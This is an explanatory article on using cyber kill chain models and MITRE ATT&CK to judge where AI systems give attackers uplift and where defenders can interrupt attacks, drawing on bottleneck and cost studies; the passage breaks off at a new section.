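# Kill chain models for AI-enabled attacks: finding where AI helps the attacker and where defenders can interrupt

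## What a kill chain model is and what it is used for

A kill chain model describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which the attacker must complete to reach the goal. Network defenders use it to work out how far an intruder has got, which defences stand in the way, and where to add the next one. The best-known version, introduced by the American defence company Lockheed Martin in 2011, divides a network intrusion into seven stages. More recently, AI developers and government advisers have used the model to judge how much AI systems help attackers, and at which stages the help matters.

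### From air warfare to computer intrusions

The idea began in the United States Air Force. In October 1996 its Chief of Staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, fix, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". The remark became an unofficial slogan, and the Air Force later added two more verbs, "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six steps are, in order, discovering a possible target, establishing exactly where it is, keeping watch on it, choosing a suitable weapon or aircraft, acting, and checking what the action achieved.

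The Air Force used the kill chain to describe its own work, and it named the steps to complete them faster. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, commanders could divert a U-2 reconnaissance plane to a new spot, send its pictures to California for analysis, and decide at a command centre in Italy whether to strike. This process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted "single-digit minutes". He also thought the intelligence side focused too much on gathering pictures, because "no target ever died in the collection process". The title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* reflects the same goal of speed.

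*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin, describes the kill chain from the side of the target, who wants to break the chain rather than shorten it. In this version, an intruder finds and engages the defender. The paper keeps the military's explanation that the process is called a chain because any one deficiency interrupts the whole process.

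They were concerned with what the security industry calls advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-funded, trained groups that return to the same organisations for years in search of commercial or military secrets. They thought ordinary practice wrongly assumed that the response to such groups starts after the break-in and that the break-in came from a flaw somebody could have fixed. Neither assumption helps much against an intruder who comes back next month with a different method.

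### The seven stages

Suppose a family bakery keeps the recipe for its most popular cake on the office computer, and an intruder wants a copy. In the scheme of Hutchins and colleagues, the intrusion runs as follows.

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches possible targets and picks one. The intruder reads the bakery's website and learns who orders the flour.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs a hidden remote-access program into a harmless-looking file, together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. The intruder prepares a booby-trapped flour price list.
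3. Delivery: the attacker gets the file to the target. The intruder emails the price list to the person who orders the flour.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, either through a software flaw or because somebody fell for a trick. The flour buyer opens the list.
5. Installation: the attacker leaves a program on the machine that keeps the way in open. The bakery's computer now has a back door.
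6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and through this channel the attacker directs it. The intruder can now work on the bakery's computer from a distance.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying, altering or destroying data. The intruder copies the recipe.

The last stage of the 2011 scheme, "actions on objectives", is broader than the others. Some intruders want the first machine only to reach others in the same network, and the stage includes this lateral movement too.

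Analysts can use the scheme to decide where to look. Somebody who discovers the back door on the bakery's computer has caught the intruder at the fifth stage, so the first four have already succeeded. The next job is to work back through them to find the email, the address that sent it and the flaw the intruder exploited. Hutchins and colleagues also wanted analysts to work forwards. If the mail filter stops the price list, someone should still examine it to learn what it would have installed, since the next copy may arrive by another route. They pointed out that conventional incident response begins only after exploitation, when more than half the chain is over, so defenders who work this way will always be late.

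### Why one break should be enough

The 2011 paper's central claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". If the attacker must complete every stage, blocking any one of them stops the attack. The bakery keeps its recipe if the filter catches the email, an update has fixed the flaw, or the firewall blocks the connection to the intruder's server.

An intruder who fails can try again, so the argument also covers repeated attempts. Its basic unit is the indicator, which Hutchins and colleagues define as any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion. Some indicators are simple facts, such as an email address. Others are computed, such as the digital fingerprint of a file, or are patterns of behaviour that combine several indicators. They argue that intruders must reuse tools and servers to keep their campaigns affordable, and that defenders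 can recognise whatever is reused. Even a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, gains the intruder little if the rest of the attack is reused.

They illustrated this with a series of three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a brand-new exploit inside the blocked file. By March the intruders have changed their packaging and their delivery route, which gets them past the defences that worked in December, but they use the same exploit again, and at least one defence still holds. By June the defenders have detection and blocking in place at every stage from weaponisation to command and control. (The paper also works through three real attempts against Lockheed Martin in March 2009.)

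Defenders can use the model to build a grid. Its rows are the seven stages, and its columns are six things a defender can do to an intruder, taken from American military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. An empty cell means the defender has no way to take that action at that stage, so it is a candidate for the next purchase.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that persistent intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders", contrary to the common wisdom of their field. This strong claim depends on the premise that changing every tool between attempts is expensive. They left modelling the intruder's costs and benefits to later research, and a technology that makes new tools cheap directly affects that premise. Lockheed Martin still promotes the model under the trademark Cyber Kill Chain, and its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* presents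 it in the same terms, as the steps adversaries must complete to achieve their objective.

### MITRE ATT&CK

The seven stages are broad, and "exploitation" alone covers many different acts. For more detail, analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed attacker behaviour. The American non-profit MITRE started it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside a network, and at first it covered only what APTs did on companies' Windows systems. MITRE compiles it mainly from published incident reports and threat intelligence.

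MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an ATT&CK tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point, and a technique as the "how". For example, getting hold of login details is a tactic, and extracting stored passwords from a machine is one technique that serves it. Sub-techniques are more specific than techniques, and procedures are the particular ways real groups have carried out a technique. In the bakery case, the tactic behind the email is initial access, and the technique is a deceptive message with a malicious attachment, aimed at a chosen person.

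Unlike the kill chain's stages, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion need not include them all, because an attacker's aims change along the way. MITRE regards the two models as complementary, which seems right, but the kill chain's claim that one break is enough to stop an attack does not carry over to ATT&CK. Version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics for company networks, according to that month's *Updates* (MITRE, 2026). An attacker who loses one technique will often have another that serves the same purpose, so to break the chain a defender has to prevent the attacker from achieving that purpose by any technique.

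MITRE also revises the catalogue twice a year, so anyone comparing two studies needs to know which version each used. In April 2026 it split a long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April list among the biggest changes in that release. The October version adds techniques for using or attacking AI, and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

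### Uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than without it. An intruder without AI still has search engines, ready-made hacking tools and other people's advice, so an AI system that only repeats what those offer provides no uplift. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the usual experiment compares the performance of a group given AI help with that of a group given existing resources. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

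*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets people do something they could not do before, which adds to the number who can attack at all. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they already could, but faster or more often. If the intruder in the bakery story cannot write the program for the back door, and an AI system writes it, that is capability uplift. If the intruder could have written it anyway, but can now attack a thousand bakeries in the week that one used to take, that is throughput uplift.

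The two can overlap. Finding a zero-day flaw can take an expert months, so a large enough gain in speed makes it feasible for many attackers who would never have attempted it. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list a separate class of risk from AI systems that act on their own, for instance by scouting targets automatically.

### Who applies kill chains to AI

AI developers routinely test their models on hacking puzzles, but a hospital or a bank cannot tell from a high score which defences to buy. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to connect test results with such decisions. They argue that the main danger is that AI could reduce the time, money or rare skill needed for the stages that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups. They compare their method to the way statisticians measure inflation, with a basket of typical attacks in place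 of a basket of groceries. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven typical attack chains. They then used incident data and a survey of experts to find the bottlenecks, which are the stages that take a large share of the effort or often make an attack fail.

They also wanted to expose gaps in testing and to show defenders where AI would help attackers most, so that defenders could strengthen those points first. They found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected reconnaissance, staying hidden and keeping access. In a post about the work, Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that the established frameworks were not designed to account for attackers who use AI.

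Companies that release AI models must decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum asks them to write out the kill chain for each threat that worries them, state how skilled they assume the attacker to be, find the steps that most obstruct that attacker, and aim their safeguards at keeping the model from helping with those steps. The Forum reports that its members have converged on two main warning signs: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack without human help. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how much uplift counts as "significant". It also notes that company policies generally set no thresholds for highly skilled groups, the attackers that Hutchins and colleagues built their kill chain model to stop.

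Third, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the chain to explain AI-enabled attacks to governments. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which they produced with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, makes no policy recommendations. Its diagram of the stages shows readers without technical training that AI can help attackers at several of them. According to the report, the help is uneven and, as of February 2026, was strongest in finding software flaws and writing malicious code.

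This agreement is weak evidence that the model fits AI-enabled attacks, because the three versions are not independent. Bengio and colleagues adapted their diagram from the Google DeepMind paper, which had adapted its own from Lockheed Martin's. Others have started from ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, for example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real cases of AI misuse by tactic and technique for the AI developer Anthropic.

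### The analyst's two questions

An analyst who applies one of these models to AI-enabled attacks needs to find out where AI makes a real difference to the attacker and where the defender can stop the attack. These may be different stages. AI might help the bakery's intruder most with wording the email, while the simplest remedy is a firewall rule that keeps the office computer from contacting unknown servers. AI may also perform very well in tests of a stage that was never very difficult for attackers.

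The analyst first chooses a model and level of detail, which determine what differences the analysis can show. The next step is to find the bottlenecks, since help at a stage that was already easy changes little. The analyst can then measure what AI adds at each stage, using laboratory tests and the record of real attacks, and combine the results into an estimate for the whole attack. That estimate needs to be checked for effects that no single stage reveals, above all the effect of an AI system that links the stages and decides what to do next. The last step is to choose where to interrupt the attack, which can be done inside the target's network and at the company that supplies the AI.

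## Choosing a model and a level of detail

The analyst has to choose the stages before measuring anything, and the choice limits what the measurements can show. An analyst who scores a stage as a whole, for example, may not notice that AI speeds up only one part of it. The main options are Lockheed Martin's seven stages, MITRE ATT&CK, a longer chain that combines the two, and a chain written for one kind of attack. Security practitioners have criticised the two best-known models for over a decade, mostly without AI in mind, but much of their criticism also applies to AI-enabled attacks.

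### The options

The seven stages are few enough that an analyst can fill them in for a whole attack, and their fixed order lets the analyst work back from whatever the defender found. But their scope is narrow. Hutchins and colleagues wrote the scheme for espionage and suggested only that intrusions "may represent a broader problem class".

ATT&CK suits an analyst who compares many incidents from different sources, because everybody can use the same names. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) note in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises analysts to map raw data to ATT&CK techniques. An analyst can also use the 15 tactics without the 227 techniques. The tactics give about twice as many rows as the seven-stage kill chain.

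The Unified Kill Chain falls between the two. Pols designed it in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks* (2017), a master's thesis at Leiden University, to analyse and compare attacks, starting with those of a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. According to an online guide from Microsoft, it combines the Lockheed Martin chain with ATT&CK and has 18 stages. It keeps a sequence, which ATT&CK lacks, and its stages, including lateral movement, cover what happens inside the network in more detail than the Lockheed Martin chain's seven. But the analyst has to find evidence for 18 stages, some of which will not apply to a given attack.

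An analyst can also write a chain for a single scenario. The Frontier Model Forum wants AI companies to write one for each threat, starting from a severe outcome and using past disasters such as the 2017 NotPetya malware as a guide. Such chains predate Lockheed Martin's 2011 paper, which mentions one for roadside bombs that runs from the bombers' funding to the attack. A scenario chain has no irrelevant stages, but it is hard to compare with another company's, and its writer may leave out the stage where AI turns out to help.

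For attacks aimed at people more than at computers, *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) sets out ten links that cover influence campaigns, fraud and espionage. Both worked at Meta, and Hutchins had been the lead author of the 2011 paper. Their chain starts before reconnaissance, with acquiring assets such as email addresses and social media accounts, because an operator usually needs those to research anybody online. Later links include disguising the accounts, testing a platform's defences, approaching chosen targets and surviving a takedown. Separate chains already existed for influence campaigns, fraud and account takeovers, but Nimmo and Hutchins objected that real operations cross these boundaries, as Ghostwriter did when it combined hacking with disinformation. Their chain fits AI-written scams better than the seven stages do, but it is less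 suitable for attacks by machines on machines, which it was not mainly designed to cover.

### Criticisms of the seven stages

The best-known attack on the model came from a security entrepreneur. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, argued that it reinforces "old-school, perimeter-focused, malware-prevention thinking". Six of the seven stages deal with getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small steps. Exploitation matters only if the attacker uses an exploit, and installation only if there is malware to install. Engel advised defenders who insisted on using the chain to concentrate on the last stage, with software that notices changes in how users and computers behave. (He had founded a company in that business.)

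Part of this criticism is unfair, since exploitation in the 2011 scheme can mean just tricking a user. But weaponisation and installation both involve a remote-access program, so malware is part of the design. Mason replied to Engel two weeks later, in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* (2014), that some of the most successful security teams had good reasons to use the chain. Mason had come across it among the largest American defence contractors, the kind of target it was made for, so their success with it is weak evidence that it suits a hospital or a bakery.

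Malone extended the model in *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference. Malone applied the seven stages only to the break-in, then added a second chain for what the attacker does inside the network and a third for tampering with the systems the attacker ultimately wants to reach, such as a queue of bank transfers or the controls of a water supply.

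Insider attacks are harder to model. If the bakery's own pastry chef wants to sell the recipe, defenders have no email to filter and no back door to find. Reidy (2013), in *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, called the intrusion kill chain excellent for outside attacks but not quite right for insiders. He proposed four stages instead: the person's tipping point from good to bad, the search for the data, its collection, and its removal.

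Cloud accounts raise the same difficulty. Suppose the bakery keeps its recipes in online storage, and an intruder logs in with a password stolen from the flour buyer. The attack skips weaponisation and installation, and the login looks like the flour buyer's own. Engel had already listed remote access without malware among the chain's blind spots. Malone proposed planning as though the attacker already had access to the internal network and any username and password, since an intruder with a valid account behaves much like an insider. Skipped stages weaken the claim that breaking the chain at one stage is enough to stop an attack, because a defence works only at a stage the attacker needs. Antivirus software that blocks installation, for example, won't stop an intruder who installs nothing.

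Critics also object that real attacks do not run in a straight line. Microsoft notes that attackers now skip stages, and Malone proposed two other shapes, a spiral and a tree whose branches are routes to the same objective. The usual defence is that the stages describe dependencies, and an intruder still cannot direct a machine before getting some access to it. Hutchins has since relaxed the scheme. The links in the Meta chain are modular, and not every operator goes through all of them. Nimmo and Hutchins also claim less than the 2011 paper did. They say that breaking a single link "can disrupt at least part of the operation", while breaking many can disrupt it comprehensively. That claim seems safer to apply to AI-enabled attacks, in which trying another route may take very little effort.

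Finally, defenders cannot see reconnaissance or weaponisation, but Hutchins and colleagues reconstructed these stages from what the defender catches later. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin's analysts opened a malicious attachment and found inside it a harmless document identical to one on an aerospace institute's website, so they knew where the attacker had gone to prepare. The next day's attachment hid its contents with the same encryption key, and a third, later that month, used the same method with a new key. Engel dismissed both stages, along with delivery, as things attackers do "behind the scenes", beyond the influence of security staff. He was wrong about delivery, where mail filters work every day.

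This works only after the defender has caught something. The detection products that companies buy also cover little of the early stages. Virkud and colleagues examined three of them and found that together they had rules for only four of ATT&CK's ten reconnaissance techniques and two of its seven techniques for preparing resources. This gap matters more for AI-enabled attacks, because an attacker may use AI heavily in this preparatory work. The AI provider may see that work when the target cannot.

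### Criticisms of ATT&CK

Because ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, a list of the techniques in an incident does not show which came first or which depended on which. Analysts can reconstruct the order for a particular attack, but the next attack may have a different one. MITRE does this reconstruction in its tests of security products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) describes how, every year since 2018, MITRE has rebuilt the typical attack chains of one or more real groups in a controlled environment and published how each product did at each step.

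The catalogue also includes only behaviour that people have reported and repeatedly verified. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception they meet is that ATT&CK is a complete summary of attacks. Verification makes the entries reliable, but it also means the catalogue lags behind attackers and can miss new methods. This is a drawback for anyone looking for attacks in which an AI system carries out several stages on its own.

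The most serious misuse of ATT&CK is counting techniques to measure security. Vendors advertise how much of ATT&CK their products "cover", and a firm that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers read 90 per cent coverage as "90% secure". To test how meaningful coverage figures are, the researchers collected the detection rules, as of October 2022, of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, commercial products that look for signs of attack on a company's computers. The vendors label most of these rules with ATT&CK techniques.

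The three products each covered between 48 and 55 per cent of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue. In the two products with risk ratings, the rules rated high-risk covered only about a quarter of the techniques. None of the three had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The available ways of detecting 21 of those work badly and often raise too many false alarms. Another 13 concern systems other than the computers that the products monitor. A vendor aiming for full coverage would therefore have to write rules that work badly.

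The products also labelled threats inconsistently. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware or hacking groups, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched fully for only one. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost the same rule for suspicious use of a standard Windows tool, but Elastic filed it under command and control and Splunk filed it under data theft. An investigator's view of what the intruder wanted would therefore depend on which product the company had bought.

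MITRE's guidelines warn users against treating the techniques as a bingo card, and one of its staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labelling might even be a good thing. Virkud and colleagues accept varied labelling when experienced people use ATT&CK to explain an incident, but they object to using ATT&CK as a score. The same objection applies to any claim that an AI model can perform some percentage of ATT&CK techniques, because the percentage counts a trivial technique the same as a very difficult one. Anyone who counts how often AI turns up under each tactic should check who assigned the labels, since two careful people may assign them differently.

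### What one broad stage can hide

Lateral movement, which the seven-stage scheme counts among the "actions on objectives", shows how much the level of detail matters. Malone, whose work was simulating attacks on companies, estimated how long a sophisticated attacker needs for it and for the other steps after the break-in:

| Step after the break-in | Time |
|---|---|
| Explore the internal network | 1 to 2 weeks or more |
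| Exploit weaknesses in internal systems | 2 days |
| Gain high-level access rights | 1 to 3 days |
| Move into restricted parts of the network | 4 hours |
| Study the systems that matter for the goal | 1 week to 3 months |
| Get into those systems | 1 hour |
| Build software to subvert them | 1 week to 3 months |
| Install it | 1 hour |
| Set it off | 1 second |

Together, the steps take between three and a half weeks and more than six months, and they all belong to one stage of the seven-stage scheme. If AI cut lateral movement from four hours to 20 minutes, that stage would be less than one per cent shorter, even at the fast end of Malone's range. An analyst who timed only whole stages would conclude that AI had made no difference.

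Defenders who spot the intruder's first jump to another machine used to have several hours to cut that machine off, and now they have 20 minutes. ATT&CK treats lateral movement as a separate tactic, so an analyst who sorts an incident's events by tactic and adds the times from the logs will see the change. Without the times, ATT&CK would not show it either. Malone's expanded chain or the Unified Kill Chain would work equally well here, and the analyst doesn't need ATT&CK's 227 techniques.

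These are one practitioner's estimates from 2016, for attacks that end in sabotage or fraud on specialised systems. A thief who only wants to copy files can skip the last five steps, which makes lateral movement a larger, though still small, share of the total.

### An attack that installs nothing

Denial of service is a different kind of test, because the attacker does not need to get in. Suppose somebody floods the bakery's ordering website with so much traffic that customers cannot reach it. Reconnaissance still applies, since the attacker has to choose the site, but weaponisation does not, because there is no remote-access program or exploit. The traffic could loosely count as delivery. After that, the attacker runs nothing on the bakery's server, leaves nothing there, and has no channel back from it. Hutchins and colleagues count loss of availability among an intruder's possible objectives,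 but only "after progressing through the first six phases".

The seven stages better describe an earlier part of the attack. To send that much traffic, an attacker has often taken over many other people's machines, each of which went through something like delivery, installation and command and control. But that happened in other networks, where the bakery cannot break the chain. An analyst who forced the flood into the seven stages might advise the bakery to improve its antivirus software, but the bakery needs spare capacity or a service that filters traffic.

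ATT&CK fits this scenario better. It lists denial-of-service techniques under its Impact tactic and has a separate technique for taking over other people's systems to use in an attack. A chain written for this scenario would need only three or four stages: gathering or renting the machines, choosing the target, sending the traffic, and perhaps adjusting it when the defenders respond. An analyst could then assess whether AI reduces the money or effort each stage takes.

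### How to choose

The choice depends mainly on the decision the analysis has to support. A company deciding what to buy for its own network can start with the seven stages and add Malone's internal ones. Someone comparing incidents reported by many organisations needs ATT&CK's shared names, usually at the level of tactics. An AI developer who wants to know whether a model would get a particular kind of attacker past a particular obstacle is better off with a scenario chain, and can attach ATT&CK labels to its stages so others can compare the results.

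After choosing a model, the analyst still has to decide which stages to divide further. A sensible rule is to split a stage if AI might help with one part but not another, or if different defences stop different parts, and otherwise to leave it whole.

A model is too coarse if most of an attack's time falls into one stage, or if two attacks that needed quite different responses look the same in it. Another sign is that incident responders insist AI changed something, but no row in the analysis changes. A stage may also be too broad if the recommended defence for it is a list of unrelated products.

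With too much detail, colleagues may label the same event differently, as the makers of the detection products did, or blocking a technique may change nothing because the attacker switches to a neighbouring one with the same purpose. There is also less evidence for each category. An analyst with a few dozen incident reports can compare 15 tactics, but will find one case or none for many of the 227 techniques, and a technique with no cases may only be one that nobody looked for. It is usually better to start with tactics and break down into techniques only those that seem to hold attackers back.

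## Finding the stages that hold attackers back

Suppose the bakery's intruder needs 30 days for the attack: 20 to write the back door, nine to study the staff, and one to write and send the email. An AI system that writes a perfect email in a second saves a day, while one that halves the work on the back door saves ten, though it might look less impressive in a test. To judge how much AI helps, the analyst needs to know how long each stage takes an attacker without it.

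In *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, the Golden Gate Institute for AI also argues that automating steps that are already cheap and easy to repeat will change little. Those steps vary by attacker. A member of the institute's expert panel remarked that state hacking groups can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI and are generally limited by their intelligence about the target. An AI system that writes exploits would help such a group much less than it would help the bakery's intruder.

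### The cost-collapse argument

The main concern of Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which they call the "cost-collapse argument", is that AI will reduce the cost of the most demanding stages enough for many more attackers to carry them out. They count time, effort, knowledge and the difficulty of repeating a stage against many targets as costs, and they concede that putting numbers on these is subjective and depends on the context. The argument holds only if cost was the obstacle and the rest of the attack remains within those attackers' means, and both conditions need checking for each kind of attack.

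### From 12,000 attempts to seven kinds of attack

They began with 12,000 attempts to use AI, spanning more than 20 countries. One of their sources covers how known APT groups used Gemini, Google's own AI model. They added a list of significant incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and breach investigations by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns.

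From this material they chose seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which smuggles instructions into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit

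Because the last criterion favoured attacks that AI seemed likely to change, Rodriguez and colleagues' basket can't show how much of all cybercrime AI would affect. The inflation statistics on which they modelled their method avoid this problem, because statisticians fill their basket with what households buy, regardless of how they expect prices to change. The 12,000 attempts show where attackers hoped AI would help, which may include tasks they could easily have done themselves, so they don't identify the bottlenecks either.

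The researchers identified bottlenecks using Mandiant's reconstructions and timelines of real attacks, along with expert judgement. The phishing bottlenecks are gathering information about the target, creating the malicious file or link, and getting it to the target. The zero-day bottlenecks include finding the flaw, building a reliable exploit, striking before anyone fixes the flaw, and keeping it secret in the meantime. The malware bottlenecks are writing the malware, hiding it, distributing it, keeping it on the machine and communicating with it, which together cover most of the kill chain. An analyst can't set priorities from a list this long, so the numbers from the researchers' expert survey are more useful.

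### Thirteen attacks, costed by stage

Ten security experts at Google estimated how many days an expert of median skill, working without AI, would have needed for each of the seven stages in 13 historical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the attack's total cost. They called a stage a bottleneck if its share was at least 10 per cent.

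| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | – | 11.00% | $16,500 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
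| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

If a year has 250 working days, the salary comes to $2,000 a day. Weaponisation then took about 100 days of one expert's time on average, reconnaissance about 22 and installation about four. The choice of salary doesn't affect the shares, because it multiplies every stage equally.

The counts in the second column, which Rodriguez and colleagues label only "n", are most naturally read as numbers of bottlenecks. They add up to 34, or between two and three per attack, so an AI system that removes one bottleneck will usually leave at least one other. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the stages in major data breaches than in other attacks.

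### How far to trust the figures

Rodriguez and colleagues do not make clear which attacks the averages cover. They rank weaponisation and reconnaissance highest "averaged across scenarios where they were bottlenecks". They cannot have calculated the percentages that way, because a bottleneck takes at least 10 per cent by definition and four of the stages average less. The seven percentages also add up to 100.46, close to the 100 expected if every average covered the same attacks, so it seems safe to treat them as the shares of an average attack.

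The dollar figures are harder to use because expensive attacks dominate them, while the percentages weight each attack equally. Weaponisation's share is less than twice reconnaissance's, but its average cost is nearly five times as high.

One attack accounts for most of the $525,000 average for actions on objectives. In the SolarWinds case, which came to light in 2020, intruders hid a back door in an update to widely used network management software and then spied on selected customers. Without SolarWinds, the average falls to $16,500. The two averages imply that this stage of the SolarWinds attack cost about $2.6 million if the average covers five attacks, or $6.6 million if it covers all 13. That is five to 13 years of one expert's work.

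Without SolarWinds, the figure falls to $16,500, which pays for only about eight days of work. Malone estimated weeks or months for the steps after the break-in. Both can be right, because Malone estimated elapsed time and the Google experts estimated effort. Still, SolarWinds is probably the relevant case for an analyst worried about long espionage campaigns.

The experts were also few, and all came from one company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the same kind of costing for more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, with only one or two experts for each. With so few, it is hard to tell how much another expert would have disagreed. Google DeepMind uses these estimates to interpret its tests of new models and to judge how well its safeguards work. As of July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda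 for the field, still listed bottleneck analysis among its suggested projects, along with a shared dataset of historical operations.

A deeper problem with measuring everything in an expert's working days is that a beginner may never finish writing an exploit, however long they try. The survey does not treat lack of skill as a barrier, so it suits throughput uplift better than capability uplift, although the cost-collapse argument is largely about people who could not attack before. It also probably misses things attackers buy, such as servers or ready-made exploits, unless the experts converted their cost into days.

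### What a free stage is worth

With those reservations, the shares allow a simple calculation. If a stage takes a share *s* of an attack's cost, and AI makes that stage *k* times cheaper, the new cost of the attack as a fraction of the old one is

1 − *s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

Weaponisation accounts for 0.3594 of the cost of an average attack. If AI halves the cost of this stage, the average attack costs 82 per cent of what it did. That falls to 68 per cent if AI makes the stage ten times cheaper, and to 64 per cent if the stage becomes free. Beyond a certain point, making the AI better at weaponisation hardly reduces the cost of an attack. Even with perfect, free help at this stage, an attacker with a fixed budget could mount only about one and a half times as many attacks as before.

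If reconnaissance became free as well, an attack would cost 45 per cent of the original amount, and the same budget would pay for a little over twice as many attacks. Actions on objectives would then be the most expensive stage, at 39 per cent of the remaining cost. If AI instead made only exploitation, delivery, command and control, and installation free, the average attack would be about 28 per cent cheaper, which is a smaller saving than free weaponisation alone would bring.

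Defenders can use the same shares, as Rodriguez and colleagues intended. A defence that doubles the cost of weaponisation makes the average attack 36 per cent more expensive, while one that doubles the cost of installation adds only 3 per cent.

However, the average attack may not resemble any of the 13. In four of them, weaponisation was not a bottleneck, so making it free would have saved less than a tenth of the cost. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, weaponisation must have made up about half the cost of the other nine. An analyst studying one kind of attack should therefore use estimates for the most similar attacks, or make new ones. An estimate for the whole attack also has to include the chance that a stage fails, which this calculation leaves out.

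### Costing one attack on one target

Before the current wave of AI, *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) proposed a way to make such estimates for new technologies, which have few past incidents to learn from. For each of the seven stages, the analyst lists what the attacker needs, which may be a skill, a physical object, software or data, a single item such as a password, or an action such as bribing somebody. The attacker must have everything on the list but can often get each thing in several ways.

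The analyst gives each of these alternatives a cost range and a confidence between 0 and 1. Adding up the cheapest alternative for each resource gives the lowest cost of the attack, and adding up the most expensive gives the highest. The analyst multiplies the confidences for the resources, so a long list of resources produces low confidence in the total. With ten resources at 0.9 each, for example, confidence in the total is 0.35.

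The main example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system, which shows the crew where the ship is. The attacker can study the system by buying a unit for $10,000 to $30,000 or by using much cheaper simulation software. Delivering the attack is expensive because the system has no internet connection, so somebody has to get onto the bridge or bribe a person who already has access. If the shipowner allowed online updates, much of this cost could disappear.

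Delivery averaged only 8 per cent of the cost in the Google survey, but on this ship it is a major obstacle, and an AI system that writes excellent malware would not help the attacker get aboard. The bottleneck depends as much on how the target is set up as on the type of attack. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's warning to AI companies that critical bottlenecks may occur at any stage.

Haga and colleagues also treat skill as a barrier. Their tool starts with nine types of attacker, from bored amateurs to state-sponsored hackers, and rules out those who lack the money, patience, skill, access or willingness to break the law that the attack requires. For the ship, the most probable attacker was a state-sponsored hacker. An analyst could run the same check with and without AI help to see which additional types of attacker could carry out the attack with AI.

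The weakness is that Haga and colleagues estimated the costs themselves. Eight security professionals tried an early version of the tool and agreed that it would raise awareness of threats, but that is not evidence that the costs were right. Haga and colleagues advise against using the method for attacks that could take many different routes. Alternative routes also make the model harder to use for defence, because making one way to get a password more expensive achieves little if another is still cheap.

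### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

Analysts cannot tell from a fall in cost how many more attacks to expect. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* approaches this by examining what limits attackers. For example, if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind in a week, what keeps them from carrying out 2,000?

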